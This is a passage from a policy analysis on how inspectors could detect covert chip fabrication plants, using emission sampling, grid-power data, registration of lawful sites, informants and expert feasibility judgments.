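| South Korea, CF4 | 360 tonnes | ± 110 tonnes |
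| China, CF4 | 4,300 tonnes | ± 2,700 tonnes |

A 28 nm plant that processes 10,000 wafers a month covers about 8,500 square meters of silicon a year. A standard default for national emission inventories is 0.9 kilograms of CF4 per square meter, so the plant would emit

8,500 × 0.9 ≈ 7,600 kilograms, or 7.6 tonnes a year

The 130 nm plant would emit at most 0.7 tonnes of CF4. The uncertainty in South Korea's estimated emissions is 14 times as large, and the uncertainty in China's is about 350 times as large. CFC-11 emissions from eastern China rose by roughly 7,000 tonnes a year, more than 900 times what this plant would emit.

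Other industries also emit these gases. Aluminum smelters are a major source of CF4, and *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* (An, Prinn and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of China's CF4 to them. NF3 is a better marker for electronics. Measurements at nine stations in China found large NF3 emissions around the Pearl and Yangtze river deltas and in Hubei, where many chipmakers operate. But those regions have tens of millions of people, so this finding does not locate individual fabs.

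Coverage is also patchy. Gosan is barely sensitive to emissions from western China or eastern Japan, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* lists India, eastern Europe, Russia and South America as poorly monitored. More stations would help. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* shows that two sites in Zhejiang pick up emissions from eastern China better than Gosan does.

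Sampling close to a suspected plant is much more promising. A standard formula for ground-level gas directly downwind is

concentration = emission rate / (π × wind speed × plume width × plume height)

The 28 nm plant emits about 0.24 grams of CF4 a second. In a wind of 4 meters a second, the plume a kilometer downwind has standard deviations of about 76 meters horizontally and 38 meters vertically, which gives a concentration of 6.6 micrograms per cubic meter, or about 2 parts per billion. Ordinary air contains less than 0.1 parts per billion. Even if the plant destroyed 90% of its emissions, a good instrument could detect the rest. Inspectors could therefore test a site from a public road, but only if they already suspected it.

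### What the grid-power study means for fabs

Parshall examines whether data from the US power grid could expose data centers split into many small sites. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s and draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much power as 20 homes.

A fab with its own meter is easy to spot because it runs around the clock. The *load factor*, average power divided by peak power, is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a data center. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9. Stolen electricity can also be detected. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what the meters recorded, and cut the thefts by over 80%.

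This part applies fairly well to a fab, since a cleanroom also runs day and night. If a small fab had its own meter, its electricity use would look unusual, but so would that of a cold store or a telephone exchange.

The owner can avoid this by hiding behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden site, and calculates how many random inspections would find at least one site with 95% probability. If inspectors visit a share f of the possible hosts and there are k hidden sites, then

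1 − (1 − f)^k = 0.95

For 131 sites among 235,000 hosts, inspectors have to visit a fraction f of about 2.3% of the hosts, or roughly 2,650 a year for two years. A fab is a single site, so k is 1 and they have to visit 95% of the hosts. The table applies this calculation to Parshall's figures.

| Hidden load | Comparable fab | Possible US hosts | Inspections a year to find one site |
|---|---|---|---|
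| 26 kW | Less than a university lab | 235,000 | 112,000 |
| 205 kW | University lab | 21,000 | 10,000 |
| 3.3 MW | Small 28 nm plant | 700 | 330 |

The US workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so it is realistic to check every site that could host a 3.3 MW fab, but not to find a very small lab this way. Inspectors could also rule out sites that lack the necessary water and drains.

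The method is much weaker against a state, which can falsify grid data or give a hidden fab its own generator. Parshall assumes the data is trustworthy and leaves out sites that generate their own power. A fab's power use is also harder to recognize than that of AI training, which rises and falls in a distinctive rhythm, because a fab's load is a mixture of pumps, heaters and fans, like that of many other factories.

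### Why lawful factories cause false alarms

Makers of sensors, LEDs, displays and solar cells use many of the same machines, gases and cleanrooms as chipmakers. *Cross Sections for Electron Collisions with NF3* (2018), for example, lists thin films, solar cells, chip etching and reactor cleaning among the uses of NF3.

Suppose a country has 1,000 lawful sites of this kind and one hidden fab, and a test flags 90% of hidden fabs and 5% of lawful sites. It would flag about 50 lawful sites, so the chance that any given flagged site is the hidden fab is

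0.9 / (0.9 + 50) ≈ 1.8%

If a second, independent test of equal accuracy also flagged a site, the chance that the site is the hidden fab would rise to about 24%.

Requiring lawful sites to register would help more, because inspectors could concentrate on unregistered ones. The best hiding place would then be a registered factory that already buys the right gases and has the right drains. Baker suggests comparing a fab's layout with its declared plans to find secret rooms. But a registered plant that openly makes controllers looks the same from outside whether or not its controllers contain the safety check, so inspectors would have to examine the chips.

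### Tips and informants

Nuclear inspectors learned of secret sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly through tips from intelligence agencies. By Baker's count, those are three of the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In the fourth, Iraq, the UN Security Council gave inspectors exceptional powers after the Gulf War. None of the investigations began mainly with the IAEA's routine checks. Iran declared one secret plant itself, but reportedly only after learning that Western intelligence agencies had found it.

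Four cases are a small sample, and almost all the evidence comes from states that had not put the IAEA's stronger inspection rules into force. The list also excludes any site that nobody found. Still, the pattern has a plausible explanation, since intelligence agencies have spies, intercepted messages and better satellite images. Intelligence would probably matter even more for chips, which lack uranium's distinctive traces.

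The evidence from chipmaking supports the same conclusion. Western agencies worked out East Germany's needs from careless talk, and Reuters described China's secret EUV prototype within a year of its completion.

The number of people involved makes a large difference. If each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that it stays secret is 0.999^(people × years):

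- 3,000 people for three years: about 0.01%
- 300 people for three years: 41%
- 15 people for one year: 99%

The true rate at which workers leak secrets is unknown and depends on their loyalty, their fear and how much each of them understands. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed hidden from the public until 1945, but the Soviet Union had spies inside it. A state may therefore be able to hide a fab from the public but not from a rival's intelligence agency.

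Governments can encourage more workers to report a hidden fab by paying informants. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received a total of $83 million. A hostile government could stop workers from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular face-to-face interviews with them.

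Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the hundreds to thousands of people with the skills for frontier AI development, chip design or chipmaking. This might work for leading-edge processes, where expertise is concentrated in a few firms. It would not work for 1 µm controllers, because too many engineers and students know how to make them, and monitoring all those people would be a serious invasion of privacy.

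### How hard experts think a covert fab would be

Scher and Thiergart judge that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules backed by whistleblower programs may be enough to detect one. Their main reason is that fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips and few companies supply the most important tools, so tracking those tools could probably prevent covert production for years. They have low confidence in most of their feasibility estimates, which assume very strong political will. They also warn that superintelligent AI might find new ways to make chips without the existing supply chain.

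Barnett and colleagues argue that rival states could easily verify a worldwide halt to making new AI chips, because chip production is expensive, large-scale and fragile. In a later paper, Barnett considers whether someone could learn to make AI chips without a huge fab, but calls this speculative and unlikely to happen soon, because new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature.

Koopmanschap and Barten agree about today's frontier chips, but they expect the barrier to weaken because a fab could be smaller and simpler once dangerous models need less computing. They therefore recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

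These judgments are not fully independent, because Scher, Thiergart, Barnett and Abecassis have all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. None of the judgments is based on a test in which someone tried to find a hidden fab, and all of them concern AI chips rather than controllers. They are still convincing for leading-edge chips, because the plants are large and depend on ASML.

The case of a 28 nm plant is less clear, since it could draw as little as 1.5 MW. A fab is normally easier to detect than the cluster of chips it supplies, but old chips use so much power that the order can reverse. At 1,000 wafers a month and a good yield, the plant would make about 1.5 million chips a year like Google's first TPU. At 75 watts each, they would draw

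1,500,000 × 75 watts ≈ 112 MW

or about 75 times as much as the plant. The owner could hide the fab and still be caught when switching on the chips. Spreading them over many small sites would make each site harder to see, but would require many more technicians and landlords. Controllers do not have this problem, because they go into separate machines that each use very little power.

### Which makers each method could catch

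The table assumes that the maker is trying to hide. It leaves out individuals making accelerators because individuals cannot make them. An organization that tried would need a plant about as conspicuous as a state's.

| Method | Individual making controllers | Organization making controllers | State making controllers | State making accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | Rarely | Only a large new plant | Likely above about 10 MW |
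| Grid power data | No | Possible, especially if the fab has its own meter | Only if outsiders can trust the data | Likely, if outsiders can trust the data |
| Tests of waste water | No | Possible | Only with access | Only with access |
| Distant air-monitoring stations | No | No | No | Not a single plant |
| Air samples near a suspected site | No | Possible if it uses plasma etching | Possible with access | Likely with access |
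| Informants and intelligence | Only if a friend or supplier talks | Fairly likely | Likely for a large plant, uncertain for a small one | Very likely |
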